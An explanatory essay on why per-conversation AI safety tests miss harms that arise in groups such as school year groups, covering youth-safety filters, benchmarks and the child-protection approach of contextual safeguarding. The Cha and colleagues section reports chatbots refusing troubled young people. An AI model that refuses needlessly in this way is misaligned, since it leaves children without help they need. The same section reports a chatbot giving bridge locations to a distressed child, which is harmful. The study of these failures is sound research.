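# Assessing AI harms in social settings rather than single conversations

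## What does it mean to assess AI harm in a social setting?

Safety evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) measures whether an AI system harms people or is likely to. Most evaluators give a model a request, or hold one conversation with it, and score the result against a rule. But people also use these systems in families, classrooms and group chats, where one person's request can hurt someone else. Assessing harm in a social setting means examining the group or place as well as the exchange between a person and a machine.

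In a hypothetical case, a fourteen-year-old asks a chatbot for a cartoon making fun of a classmate who dropped a lunch tray. The request contains no slurs, threats or sexual content, and the cartoon breaks none of the developer's rules. The pupil posts it to the year group's shared chat. By bedtime, a dozen others have copied it, added captions and asked their own chatbots for sequels. The classmate reads all of it and stays at home for the rest of the week. An evaluator who read every one of the chatbot conversations would pass them all, even though the classmate was harmed.

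If the developer forbade pictures that mock real people, an ordinary test would catch the first request. But the ban would also block harmless uses. Close friends might put the same cartoon on a birthday card, and the picture alone wouldn't show the difference. Some developers may think that tradeoff is fair, though they would be setting a rule for every user to fix a problem in one year group.

Children drew unkind pictures of each other long before chatbots existed, so they may bear some of the blame. How much harm the chatbot did depends on what counts as harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a paper on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, defines harm as leaving the user or other humans worse off overall than they would have been without the product, or with a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, the chatbot added little harm if the pupil would have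 drawn the cartoon by hand and others in the chat would have reacted in the same way. It added a good deal if it made the picture good enough to share and the sequels effortless to produce. Nobody can tell which is true from the cartoon alone. The paper also does not weigh harm to some people against benefit to others. That simplification is harder to maintain in a year group, where a hundred pupils may have enjoyed a joke that made one pupil stay at home.

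Using AI is ordinary for young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Use varies by country. Almost 40% of young Brazilians use AI daily, against about 20% in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, where nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. These figures don't measure how many young people have been affected by something a friend made with AI.

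### Four things one might assess

An evaluator who heard about the cartoon could examine a single reply, a long conversation with one user, a reply judged against that user's circumstances, or the setting in which several people encountered the result. This choice determines what evidence the evaluator collects and whose injuries that evidence can show.

To assess a single reply, the evaluator needs only the request, the picture and a rule. This is quick and repeatable, but it shows how the model behaved, not whether anyone suffered. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test built on concerns that psychologists raised about chatbots, scores behaviours that earlier evidence links to later harm. Its documentation says that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

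An evaluator can learn more from a long conversation. If the pupil came back to the chatbot every evening for a month, the full transcript might show that the requests grew crueller in small steps, or that the model hesitated in the first week but no longer did by the third. But that transcript would still cover only one pupil. The dozen others who asked for sequels have their own transcripts, each short and mild, and the evaluator has no reason to compare them.

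Whether a reply is safe can depend on the user's circumstances. Advice on cutting calories may suit one person but endanger someone with an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared safety scores from an evaluator that knew nothing about the user with scores from one that had detailed information. The informed evaluator rated the replies less safe, especially for highly vulnerable users. When the prompts included details a real user might plausibly disclose, scores for the most vulnerable users improved slightly, but a gap between the two evaluators remained.

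This is a real improvement on judging replies without knowing who asked, but it would probably not protect the classmate, because the information describes the person who typed the request, and in the cartoon story that person is in no danger. An evaluator who knew that the pupil had bullied this classmate before would surely mark the reply down. But the chatbot would also need to know about the bullying to respond differently, and few bullies would mention it.

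All three are *per-conversation tests*, safety tests that score a model's reply, or one conversation with one user, against a rule or rubric. A *setting* is a bounded social place with its own members and norms, such as a group chat, a school or a platform. In a *setting-level assessment*, the assessor asks whether such a place has become safer or more dangerous for its members since an AI system entered it. For the year-group chat, the assessor would want to know whether pupils tend to pile on or tell each other to stop, whether any adult reads the chat, and whether the classmate had friends in it before the cartoon appeared. None of that is in a chatbot's logs. Child protection already has an approach, called contextual safeguarding, that looks at places and peer groups in this way.

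An AI system's output can reach a social setting even when the system takes no part in it. In the example, a pupil shared the chatbot's output in the year-group chat, where the chatbot itself had never posted.

The classmate is a *third party*, meaning a person affected by an AI system's output who did not ask for it and may not know about it. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the related term "non-user" for someone who never operates an assistant but is affected because it holds information about them, picks up their voice or image, or produces something they are exposed to. They attribute the neglect of these people to a "single-user assumption" in the way developers build assistants. The standard format for feeding a conversation to a language model has one role for human input, the user, so the classmate can appear only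 as a subject of the request. Training also rewards replies that suit the user.

Research on AI assistants that affect more than one person has mostly studied the people who interact with them directly. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and identified 118 risks. Of the 123 entries classifying the additional people involved, 100 concerned direct involvement, such as sharing an assistant or dealing with one that acts for somebody else, and 23 concerned indirect involvement. Thirty-one of the risks came from enterprises and other organisations, and two came from education. The review covers only assistants that are built on language models and usually organised around one user, so its counts reflect what researchers have studied and are a poor guide to where harm occurs.

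*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" to mean a trained model together with any later adjustments and any input or output filters, ready to be built into a product. A *deployed system* is an AI system that has been built into a product people can use. In the cartoon example, a button that sends the picture straight to a group chat, or a label that marks it as machine-made, is part of the product, so an evaluator who tests the model alone won't see either.

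### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

The idea that safety depends on more than the model entered AI evaluation largely through that 2023 paper, in which Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrowed it from safety engineering. Engineers handling hazardous materials in confined processes used to examine each component, list the ways it could fail, and judge the whole system by those checks. This method fails when people and software interact freely, because parts that each work properly can combine to cause an accident. The cartoon is an accident of this kind, since every reply passed its own check.

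The paper divides evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more of the system's surroundings. At the *capability* layer, an evaluator tests the system and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters. At the *human interaction* layer, the evaluator studies people using the system, through experiments, user research or monitoring of real use. At the *systemic impact* layer, the evaluator studies the larger structure the system has become part of, such as an institution, an economy or the natural environment, using methods that include pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts.

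The paper uses misinformation as its example. A capability test can establish how often a model produces false statements. Whether readers believe them depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the product marks the content as synthetic, so evaluators also have to study readers. Whether public knowledge gets worse depends on still other factors, including whether there are institutions that check facts. An evaluator can work on all three layers at once, but good results at one do not guarantee good results at the next. In practice, few evaluations covered the outer layers. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, put 5.3% of the evaluations their team had found at the systemic layer.

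A school or a group chat doesn't fit well into either of the outer layers. Much of the human interaction layer concerns what the paper calls the "human–AI dyad", one person and one system. This layer also includes effects on people exposed to a system's outputs, so it could cover the classmate, but researchers typically study it by recruiting users and observing them as they use a system. The systemic layer covers labour markets, political polarisation and the water that data centres use for cooling. A year group of 180 is too large for a study of pairs, and harm to it would not show up in national statistics.

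Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries between the layers of their framework as gradual, and say that systemic evaluation can also cover "smaller, more localised systems", such as care in a clinic. They also mention cheating on school assignments, and observe that a person may trust a system more when friends and colleagues all use it. The framework therefore has room for social settings, but it lacks a worked method for assessing them. Its fullest example, misinformation, moves from the individual reader to the public at large.

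In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) object to treating society as uniform. They describe a school as a social space with its own norms and values, some of which conflict with those outside it. Pupils in American schools have narrower rights of free speech than adults in public life, staff may watch them more closely, and people accept that learners need room to make mistakes in front of each other. The same AI output can therefore do more damage in a school than elsewhere.

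The analysis of misinformation in education places pupils' poor assessment results in the first layer, strain between learners and teachers in the second, and loss of trust in teachers, tools or fellow pupils in the third. This separates a pupil's relations with a teacher from trust among classmates, although both can break down in the same room in the same week. The analysis is based on educational theory and has no data from schools, but it shows that harms in a single place can fall into different layers, which makes the scheme awkward to apply.

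*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares recorded AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors, and labels each harm by the layer at which it arose. Of the 1,894 incidents in its breakdown, 1,107 were classified under capability, 472 under human interaction and 315 under systemic effects. Two language models did the coding. On a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.73 to 0.80 for the layer. The second range is still respectable, but the gap suggests that it is harder to say where a harm arises than what kind of harm it is. The incidents come from press coverage and involve companies registered with the US securities regulator, so the data would be unlikely to include harm confined to one school year group.

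The layers are hard to separate, and so are the responsibilities for evaluating them. Weidinger and colleagues give model developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, application developers the main responsibility for evaluating human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies much of the responsibility for assessing systemic effects. In the cartoon example, the chatbot's developer has the original request, the messaging company has the chat, and the school has the attendance register. Even if each evaluated its own part conscientiously, none would learn what happened.

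### The question of cost

Linking those records, or sending someone to study the year group, costs far more than scoring replies. Weidinger and colleagues describe a "realism trade-off" between the expense of an evaluation and the validity of its results. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat throughout a model's development and easy to apply widely, but long studies of a particular place come closest to what people experience. A researcher who spent two terms with one year group would learn a lot about it, but would impose on the pupils and could not be sure that other schools were similar.

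The question is when a setting-level assessment finds harm that per-conversation tests miss, and whether those findings justify the cost. The answer may well differ between a group chat that includes a chatbot, a school, and a platform with millions of members. The assessment may also not be worth its cost. If reading ordinary transcripts more carefully would catch most of the same harm, developers should pay for that instead.

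## What do per-conversation tests measure, and what do they miss?

In a per-conversation test, an evaluator writes or collects prompts that a user might send and gives each one to the model, often several times, because the same prompt can produce different replies. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, checks each reply against a rule, such as a ban on instructions for self-harm. The failure rate is the share of replies that break the rule, so if 30 replies in 1,000 break it, the rate is 3%.

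That figure describes how the model behaved on those prompts, under that rule, according to that judge. Changing any of the three can change it. Recent work on AI safety for children shows how researchers have chosen them.

### Where the prompts come from

For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began by asking 15 young Americans, 11 aged 13 to 17 and four aged 18 to 21, to export their chat histories from services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. The participants chose what to share and handed over 344 conversations. The researchers split these into 3,999 "snippets", each a single exchange between a participant and the AI, and labelled 918 of them as risky.

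That was too few to cover the 91 kinds of risk on their list, so they had one language model invent scenarios and another write the dialogues. This added 8,450 snippets and brought the dataset, YAIR, to 12,449. The dataset still lacks some of the gravest scenarios, such as a chatbot helping to simulate child abuse, because the language models refused to write them.

Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, started from published incidents instead. Kong drew up six categories of risk from the guidelines of three organisations, including the American Psychological Association, and checked them against two databases of AI incidents. For education, Kong picked 13 incidents that involved someone using an AI system, gave the title and description of each to a small language model, and asked it for five harmful prompts that a pupil might have typed. This produced 65 unsafe prompts, 37 of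 them about cheating, and Kong added 65 harmless ones for comparison.

Kong's method is fast, since a new incident could become a set of test prompts within the hour. But it can only cover reported incidents, and the instructions were to produce prompts that showed harmful intent. A test built this way might include a request to humiliate a classmate, but probably not a request for a funny cartoon about a dropped lunch tray.

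### How good the judge is

People are slow to judge conversations. Three researchers labelled the donated conversations in YAIR, and they first had to label 15% of them separately to check that they agreed. A model can judge thousands of replies in the time it takes a person to read a few dozen. Companies also run similar software, called moderation filters, on live conversations. Kong tested filters of this kind rather than chatbots, as did Yu and colleagues. They gave each filter material already labelled safe or unsafe and counted how often its output matched the label.

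*Recall* is the share of risky exchanges that a filter catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. Yu and colleagues tested the filters on 2,921 exchanges, of which 1,852 were risky. If a filter could use a list of risks supplied by the researchers, the table gives its score with the YAIR list.

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 91% |
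| LLaMA Guard 3 | 8% | 92% |
| Perspective API | 23% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 44% | 89% |
| Aegis | 66% | 84% |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 88% |

OpenAI's filter was nearly always right when it flagged an exchange, but it caught only about 85 of the 1,852 risky ones. YouthSafe, the researchers' own filter, did best, as expected, since they had trained it on the rest of the same dataset. These results are from 2025, and companies may well have improved their filters since. The test also gave the filters one exchange at a time, without the earlier messages, so it could not show whether they would detect a risk that built up over a long conversation.

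The share of risky exchanges in the test set also affects the score. Risky exchanges made up 63% of the test set but only 23% of the snippets from donated conversations. If YouthSafe made errors at the same rates on 1,000 exchanges with the donated mix, it would raise about 365 alarms, of which about 160 would be false. Its precision would fall from 88% to about 56%.

Kong tested three versions of Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta. The filters classified 67% to 72% of the prompts correctly but caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe ones. Two of the three let through a prompt that asked for a way to cheat on a maths test using AI. That may have more to do with the filters' rules than with how well they apply them. Developers build such filters mainly to catch things like violence, sexual content and self-harm, and a filter with no rule against cheating isn't designed to block it. Kong names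 vague definitions of "unsafe" as a key challenge. Until testers and developers agree on a definition, a low score can mean either that a filter works badly or that its developers defined "unsafe" differently from the testers.

### What counts as a safe reply

People who work with children may object to the rules themselves. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The researchers prepared 12 messages from imaginary young people in trouble, based on documented cases of harm, and collected two real chatbot replies to each. Every practitioner reviewed two or three scenarios and judged whether the replies would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same.

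In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked a chatbot for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and it helped. Nothing in the exchange would have broken a rule against sexual or violent content, but the practitioners were alarmed that the reply ignored the relationship. In another, a young person who had just failed a test asked where to find high bridges, and one practitioner worried about a reply that gave the locations.

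Many child-safety tests count a refusal as a pass. The practitioners often thought refusal was itself harmful, because a child who already believes that nobody will help may take it as confirmation and stop asking. Cha and colleagues therefore distinguish "surface-level safety", avoiding prohibited content, from "practical safety", which depends on whether a reply is likely to improve or worsen the young person's situation. They also criticise a benchmark that treats a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party as inappropriate for a classroom. A teenager whose friend has just passed out needs the answer, even though the question may be out of place in a maths lesson.

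Practical safety is harder to score. When a chatbot advised a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner thought the advice could be very dangerous and another approved of it. A third found it hard to say whether a reply was appropriate when the child could get the same information from Google. Nineteen interviews about invented, single-message scenarios can't produce a failure rate, and the researchers present expert judgement as one source of evidence among several. Still, the disagreement suggests that some of the precision in a failure rate comes from choosing a rule that is easy to apply.

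In this study, even practical safety is about the young person who is typing, so judging replies by it would probably not protect the classmate in the cartoon story.

### Which evaluations are common and which are rare

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI, most of them from conferences on how people use computers. They paired each reported risk with any countermeasure the studies described, which gave 80 pairs. Researchers had only proposed the countermeasure in 40 of these pairs and had evaluated it in 14.

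Those evaluations often measured technical performance, such as accuracy or recall, or whether users completed a task. These measures can be a poor guide to how well a safeguard protects young people. One filter for sexual risk, trained on conversations in which adults had posed as minors, did badly on young people's real Instagram messages. None of the 100 studies followed young people over a long period, and none tested a safeguard after users had time to find ways around it. Saha and colleagues describe research on the links between home, school, friends, platforms and services as "nearly empty", although some of the problems that participants found hardest arose there.

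The review counts countermeasures and leaves out most clinical and industry research, so it doesn't measure what share of all AI safety testing is per-conversation. It does show that academic researchers who study youth and AI have rarely checked whether a safeguard protects anyone in daily life.

A few of the reviewed studies reported effects that no test of replies would detect. In classrooms, some children went quiet when their peers dismissed their comments using an AI system's answers. Pupils began asking the AI questions they would once have asked each other, and the quieter ones asked their teachers even less than before. The AI's answers may have been correct and polite every time.

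### Following one user for longer

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should study repeated interaction. It describes a hypothetical college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the usual tests, but the student slowly comes to depend on the companion and lets it shape their decisions.

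A tester who sends one message and reads one reply will miss several ways that harm can develop. Small effects can add up, so that a slight bias that hardly matters in one answer affects a manager's hiring decisions after a hundred. Users can become attached to a model through replies that each seem merely kind when read alone. Some behaviour appears only later in a conversation, as when a model starts to express human-like desires after a few turns.

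The paper proposes measuring what happens to people. An evaluator would first describe how a property of the model might shape its behaviour and how that behaviour might affect the user, then look for the effect. The evidence could come from records of real conversations, from experiments with volunteers or from simulated users. Conversation records show what people really do, and there are enough of them to study rare events. Experiments give the researcher more control but cost more and feel less like ordinary life. The paper relies on argument and examples, so it doesn't estimate how much harm the usual tests miss.

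Ibrahim and colleagues' list of harmful uses separates deliberate misuse, unintended harm to the user and unintended harm to somebody else, such as a job applicant whom a manager rejects on a biased model's advice. But their three targets for measurement are the user's beliefs and feelings, the user's actions, and whatever the user and the model produce together. An evaluator who measured all three might learn that the manager had made a bad decision, but would not learn what happened to the applicant.

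### Knowing more about one user

*Safe for Whom?* instead keeps the conversation short and tells the judge more about the person. The researchers based their prompts on Reddit posts about health and money, choosing six questions on each of eight themes, such as debt management and home ownership. They put these questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. Professionals in healthcare and finance then wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, for example a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

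Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored every reply twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once given a client's profile. For highly vulnerable clients, the average score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with all three chatbots, on both health and money. For clients with low vulnerability, it stayed at about 5 or rose towards 6. The generic score alone would therefore have slightly understated how safe the advice was for some low-vulnerability clients and greatly overstated it for highly vulnerable ones.

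Users might close this gap themselves by explaining their situation. To test this, the researchers rewrote the questions to include one, three or five facts from the client's profile. One version started with the facts professionals considered most important for safe advice, and the other with the facts regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. This time the chatbots received the facts too and could change their replies.

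For highly vulnerable clients, adding facts about the client raised the score from the judge who saw the client's profile from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from the judge who did not see it. The order of the facts made no significant difference, because users' own top five facts largely matched the professionals' top five, with an average overlap of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money.

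The exact scores depend on o3 and the wording of its instructions, and nobody checked them against the judgement of human experts. After reading about someone poor, ill and alone, o3 might give almost any advice a lower score. But the drop appeared in all six combinations of chatbot and subject, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

Unlike the imaginary clients, who knew the facts they left out, a pupil asking for a joke about a classmate may not know the facts that matter.

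### Why ten passes don't add up to safety

Suppose ten pupils in the same year group each ask a chatbot for one mild joke about the same classmate. None is cruel, and a judge passes all ten replies, so the failure rate is zero. The pupils post the jokes in the year-group chat in one afternoon, and the classmate reads them one after another.

A failure rate counts each reply separately. Suppose ten pupils each get an AI to write a joke about the same classmate. To estimate the total harm from the failure rate, an evaluator would have to assume that each joke does the same damage whatever the other nine pupils do. If one joke on its own does an amount of harm *h*, ten would then do 10*h*. But the classmate might shrug off one joke by lunchtime, so that *h* is close to nothing, and conclude after the tenth that her whole year group is laughing at her. The total would then be far more than 10*h*.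 Or the first joke might do most of the damage, making the total far less. The evaluator can't tell which from the replies alone.

The jokes share a target and an audience, which matters but doesn't affect the failure rate. The rate would be the same for ten jokes about ten different pupils, ten about a popular boy who had asked for them, or ten that nobody ever sent. Per-conversation tests can also overstate harm, because a crude insult that the user reads and deletes counts as a failure even though it may hurt no one.

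A judge who read all ten conversations together might notice that the same name kept coming up, but someone would first have to know that the conversations were related. The pupils may use chatbots from different companies, and Maya in one conversation may not be the same person as Maya in another.

An evaluator could instead add the missing facts to the test prompt, such as that nine other pupils had already posted jokes about Maya. A good model might then suggest leaving her alone. That would be useful to know, but in practice few pupils would volunteer this information, and the first to ask couldn't, because the other nine jokes wouldn't exist yet. A stricter rule would fail all ten replies, but it would also block friendly jokes, as a ban on mocking pictures would.

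### The case for testing replies

There is still a good case for spending most of a testing budget on individual replies, mainly because developers can test them before release. If a model gives the locations of high bridges to a child who sounds desperate, the developer can discover and fix that before any real child asks. A school can't show that a chatbot has damaged a year group until the damage has happened. Testers can also try situations that no ethical researcher would stage with children.

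Per-conversation tests are repeatable too. Yu and colleagues gave six filters the same 2,921 exchanges to see which did best. Researchers can't compare six chatbots in a school this way, because they can't repeat the school year with the same pupils. When Yu and colleagues trained their own filter without the synthetic dialogues, its recall fell from 89% to 67%, which showed how much those dialogues had helped. A developer can run the same kind of comparison after every change to a model.

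A particular developer can also use the results to see what to repair. On privacy risks, the best of the existing filters missed 60% of the exchanges it should have caught, while YouthSafe missed 16%. By contrast, if bullying at a school gets worse in the year that pupils take up chatbots, the cause might be one of four companies' products, a new phone policy, or a quarrel that began over the summer, and each company could reasonably say that the evidence didn't show its product was responsible.

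The tests also take few resources; Kong built and ran one during an internship. For some of the worst harms to third parties, a single reply is enough to identify the harm. A fake nude of a classmate is wrong whoever sees it, so a tester can count how often a system agrees to make one without knowing anything about the school.

The usual objection to these tests is that they measure behaviour and leave the harm to guesswork. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a partial answer. Once an experiment with people has shown that a behaviour leads to harm, testers can go back to checking for the behaviour alone, which is quick. The same might work for groups. If a study of several schools found that teasing turned into a pile-on mainly when the chatbot offered to make another joke, a developer could test for that offer in an afternoon.

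## What is contextual safeguarding?

*Contextual safeguarding* is an approach to child protection in which professionals assess and change the places and peer groups where young people come to harm, as well as supporting the young people themselves. Carlene Firmin, now a professor of social work at Durham University, coined the term in 2014. She was writing about *extra-familial harm*, which young people suffer outside the family, from peers or from adults unconnected to their carers. It includes sexual assault by other pupils, knife attacks, and exploitation by gangs that make children sell drugs.

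Firmin's doctoral research, *Peer on peer abuse* (2015), analysed nine cases in which young people had raped or murdered their peers. *Contextual Safeguarding* (Firmin and Lloyd, 2020), a briefing on the approach, reports that 145 young people were affected. The professionals involved had concentrated on individual children. Firmin's 2020 paper for the probation inspectorate, also titled *Contextual Safeguarding*, reports that the dangers in the children's friendship groups, schools and neighbourhoods persisted even after criminal sentences, including custody.

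Sara, a girl from these early reviews, was 13 when a group of young people was exploiting her at school, at bus stops and in fast-food restaurants. As Firmin (2026) recounted in her *23rd Kilbrandon Lecture*, social workers assessed Sara and her mother, decided that her mother was doing all she could, and closed the case. Sara later committed offences, and the authorities took her into care and then put her in secure accommodation. Other girls had seen the group assault her and knew she had been sent away after telling someone. When the same group assaulted them, they kept quiet for a long time because they expected to be sent away too.

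The social workers were doing what the system equipped them to do. England had built child protection around parents who abuse their children or can't protect them. A social worker could send a mother on a parenting course but couldn't open a case about a place, such as a bus stop. When an assessment found nothing wrong at home, services often took no further action. Police and community safety teams dealt with public places, but their job was to reduce crime.

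Firmin's nine cases are an extreme sample, chosen because each involved a rape or murder. They can show what professionals overlooked, but not how many similar friendship groups never hurt anyone. Later audits and case reviews in 11 local areas found similar limits in child protection, which makes it less likely that the nine cases were exceptions.

### How harassment becomes normal

Firmin took her theory from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A *field* is a social space with its own rules about what is acceptable. *Capital* is whatever gives a person standing there, such as money, friends or knowing how to behave. People who spend time in a field develop a *habitus*, a feel for its rules, and come to follow them without thinking. In *Safeguarding Podcast* (Fairbrother, 2019), Firmin explained this with Bourdieu's example of a tennis player who runs to the net without stopping to recall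 what the coach said.

Schools have unwritten rules as well as written ones. Lloyd and Bradbury (2022), in *Zero tolerance to sexual harm in schools*, studied four English schools, including a faith academy that promised severe punishment for sexual harm. Pupils there said that unwanted touching and groping happened "all the time". If a boy at such a school gropes a girl in the corridor, under the written rules she should tell a teacher, who may have him excluded. But telling would break the pupils' unwritten rule against being a "snitch". Girls at the academy told the researchers that the school might punish the boy, but other pupils would punish the girl more.

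In Bourdieu's terms, the girl would lose capital by reporting the boy, while he might lose none by groping her. So she laughs it off and her friends look away. The next girl learns to do the same by watching them, and eventually nobody has to explain it. In the academy's survey, 51% of pupils said they would not tell a teacher about a concern over sexual harm, and 24% said they would. A head teacher who counted reports could easily conclude that the school had little harassment.

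At a school for children with special needs, which treated sexual harm as a welfare matter, every pupil surveyed said they would tell a teacher if they felt unsafe. This is limited evidence for the gentler policy, because staff were in the room to help pupils answer, and the pupils and the question were different. Lloyd and Bradbury did not set out to test whether zero tolerance works, but their interviews make it plausible that a harsh written rule can strengthen an unwritten one, because pupils who expect an exclusion have more reason to resent whoever causes it.

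Adults can help to make harassment normal too. Lloyd and Walker point out in *How schools are addressing harmful sexual behaviour* that English guidance warns staff against dismissing it as "just banter". They collected audits that marked 14 schools from 0 to 2 on each of 28 items, so each item could total at most 28 points. Referring incidents to social care scored 27, dealing with victim-blaming and gendered language 18, and support for positive relationships between pupils 14. Ten of the schools marked themselves and all had volunteered, so the totals may well be too high. Even so, these schools evidently found it easier to write a referral procedure than to change how pupils talked to each other.

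Bourdieu's theory helps explain why a lesson on consent might do little for the boy in the corridor if his friends still admire him afterwards. It doesn't predict which schools will have a problem or how much changing the rules would help. It also doesn't imply that the setting is always at fault. Firmin told Fairbrother that a park might be perfectly safe while one child struggles to get on with people there, in which case the child needs the help.

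### The four parts of the framework

Firmin's 2016 framework turned this theory into four requirements for child protection services. Services must target the setting where the harm happened, work from child welfare law, form partnerships with people who have influence in that setting, and measure outcomes there.

If someone has been grooming children in a park, targeting the setting means assessing the park and making a plan for it, while also helping the children. The plan might include cutting back bushes so people can see across the park, running activities there, and sending youth workers to spend time with the teenagers.

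Contextual safeguarding works from child welfare law, so the main purpose of a plan is to meet the children's needs. Police may still be involved, but clearing teenagers out of the park would not count as success. In 2018 the government revised *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, the statutory guidance for England, to say that plans for harm outside the family should address the child's surroundings as well as the child. Firmin conceded to Fairbrother that people had reason to complain that the revision came before anyone had a blueprint for carrying it out.

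Which partners are useful depends on the place. In a takeaway, they are the counter staff, who might notice a stranger offering food to one teenager after another until one accepts. In a park, they might be dog walkers or gardeners. In *An introduction to contextual safeguarding*, a March 2026 interview for the British children's charity NSPCC, Firmin said that blanket training for shopkeepers and taxi drivers works poorly because they struggle to see how it applies to them. She recommends going to them with a concern about a particular street and asking what they could do.

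Measuring outcomes in the setting means checking whether the park has become safer or whether another child has replaced the one who left. In Sara's case, moving her away left the group free to assault the other girls.

Numbers about a setting can also be misleading. Some fast-food restaurants followed advice to switch off their internet because teenagers were gathering there and adults were recruiting them into crime. The teenagers left, and the complaints about antisocial behaviour stopped. But some adults then offered the teenagers internet access in their flats and exploited them in return. In her lecture, Firmin said that this wasn't contextual safeguarding, because it dispersed young people without meeting their needs. She said the same about an attempt to take the roof off a bus stop so that teenagers would get wet, and about using cameras to monitor young people or mapping their friendships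 to break them up.

She is probably right that the restaurants had misunderstood the idea. But if every bad result counts as a misunderstanding, nobody can show that the approach has failed. Firmin herself wrote in 2020 that its effects needed more research.

### Level 1 and Level 2

Professionals use the framework in two ways. In *Level 1 work*, they help an individual while taking settings into account. In *Level 2 work*, they assess and change the setting itself.

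Firmin and Lloyd give examples from the areas that first tried contextual safeguarding. In Hackney, in London, and Knowsley, in north-west England, staff taking new referrals began recording the location of the harm as well as the child's home address. This is Level 1 work, because the case was still about the child. In Swansea, after several referrals about violence in one area, staff opened a case file for the area itself, which is Level 2 work. Hackney did this for a school where there were concerns about sexual exploitation and drugs. A social worker led an assessment of the school, an independent officer chaired a conference about it, and the school, the youth service and later some local businesses carried out most of the resulting plan.

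For the classmate in the cartoon story, Level 1 work might mean asking her where she feels unsafe, learning that the year-group chat is the worst place, and finding a teacher she can go to when something appears there. Level 2 work would mean finding out why a dozen pupils joined in and none objected, then working with the year group to change that. If the school did only the Level 1 work, the same thing might happen to another pupil.

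Any professional can start Level 1 work alone, according to Firmin and Lloyd, but Level 2 work needs commitment from senior managers. By 2026 Firmin's team had worked with more than 90 local authorities in England, Wales and Scotland. That figure indicates how widely the idea has spread, but it doesn't include how many of those authorities have opened a file on a place such as a park.

### Weighing settings, mapping friends and finding guardians

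Professionals decide where to start by using *context weighting* ("context" is Firmin's word for a setting). The people involved discuss where a young person is safest and least safe, then check whether the plan deals with the most dangerous place. They might agree that a girl is most at risk at school and next most at risk among her friends, and notice that their plan is a parenting course for her mother, because that was the service available. Nobody calculates a score. The answer can change, so they have to repeat the discussion as they learn more.

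Young people can contribute through *safety mapping*, in which a worker gives them a map and asks them to colour in the places where they feel safe, unsafe or neither. A bus station might feel fine at three in the afternoon but frightening at ten at night. Sometimes the map shows that a young person has to cross an unsafe area to reach the programme that is supposed to help them.

In a *peer-group assessment*, workers map a young person's friendships, often with the young person's help. They ask who is close to whom, who tends to lead, who follows, and which friends offer protection. They also look for connections between cases. Firmin told Fairbrother about a girl who said that several young people had sexually assaulted her. Most of those young people already had plans with children's services or youth offending teams, but nobody had connected the plans. The girl got a mentor and a course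 on healthy relationships, and then had to move out of the area. Services had spent a lot of money on the group without making her much safer.

*Guardianship* is the ability of the people in a setting to protect the young people there. A traditional assessment covers whether parents can protect their child. Firmin wants assessors to consider everyone who might protect the child, including teachers, bus drivers and other pupils. One measure she proposes is whether young people can name an adult they trust in a given place. An adult the school considers approachable counts only if pupils agree. This could be a useful check on a school's opinion of itself, though a pupil may trust an adult who turns out to be unhelpful or harmful.

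### The boy who started coming to school

Firmin told the NSPCC about a boy who was always late and skipped lessons but showed no other sign of trouble. His school punished him, which made no difference, then contacted children's services. They learned that he had a disabled sibling and guessed that mornings at home were chaotic. His family said that wasn't the problem. Children's services provided support at home anyway, and he went on skipping lessons.

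Then his parents were threatened with a fine. He began to arrive on time every day and stayed in his lessons. By the usual measure, the threat worked better than anything else anyone had tried.

Some months later, Firmin had to review the boy's case because a group of young people from his school had sexually and physically assaulted him outside the school. He explained that he used to wait until the other pupils were in their classrooms before entering the building, and until the teachers had arrived before entering a class. He used the toilets during lessons because other pupils assaulted him there at break. He had been coming in late to stay safe, and he stopped because he knew his parents couldn't afford the fine.

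This is one boy's story, and Firmin chose it because it makes her point. Most pupils who start attending school again are presumably better off. But the attendance record would look the same whether a boy had stopped being afraid or had only become more afraid of the fine. To tell the difference, the school would have had to find out what happened in the corridors and toilets, which it could have learned from the boy.

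### Five teenagers in a hostel

In Firmin's other case, professionals feared that criminals were exploiting five 16- and 17-year-olds who lived in the same hostel. The professionals proposed housing the teenagers separately, but the teenagers didn't want to move and said they would run away from any new placements to be together.

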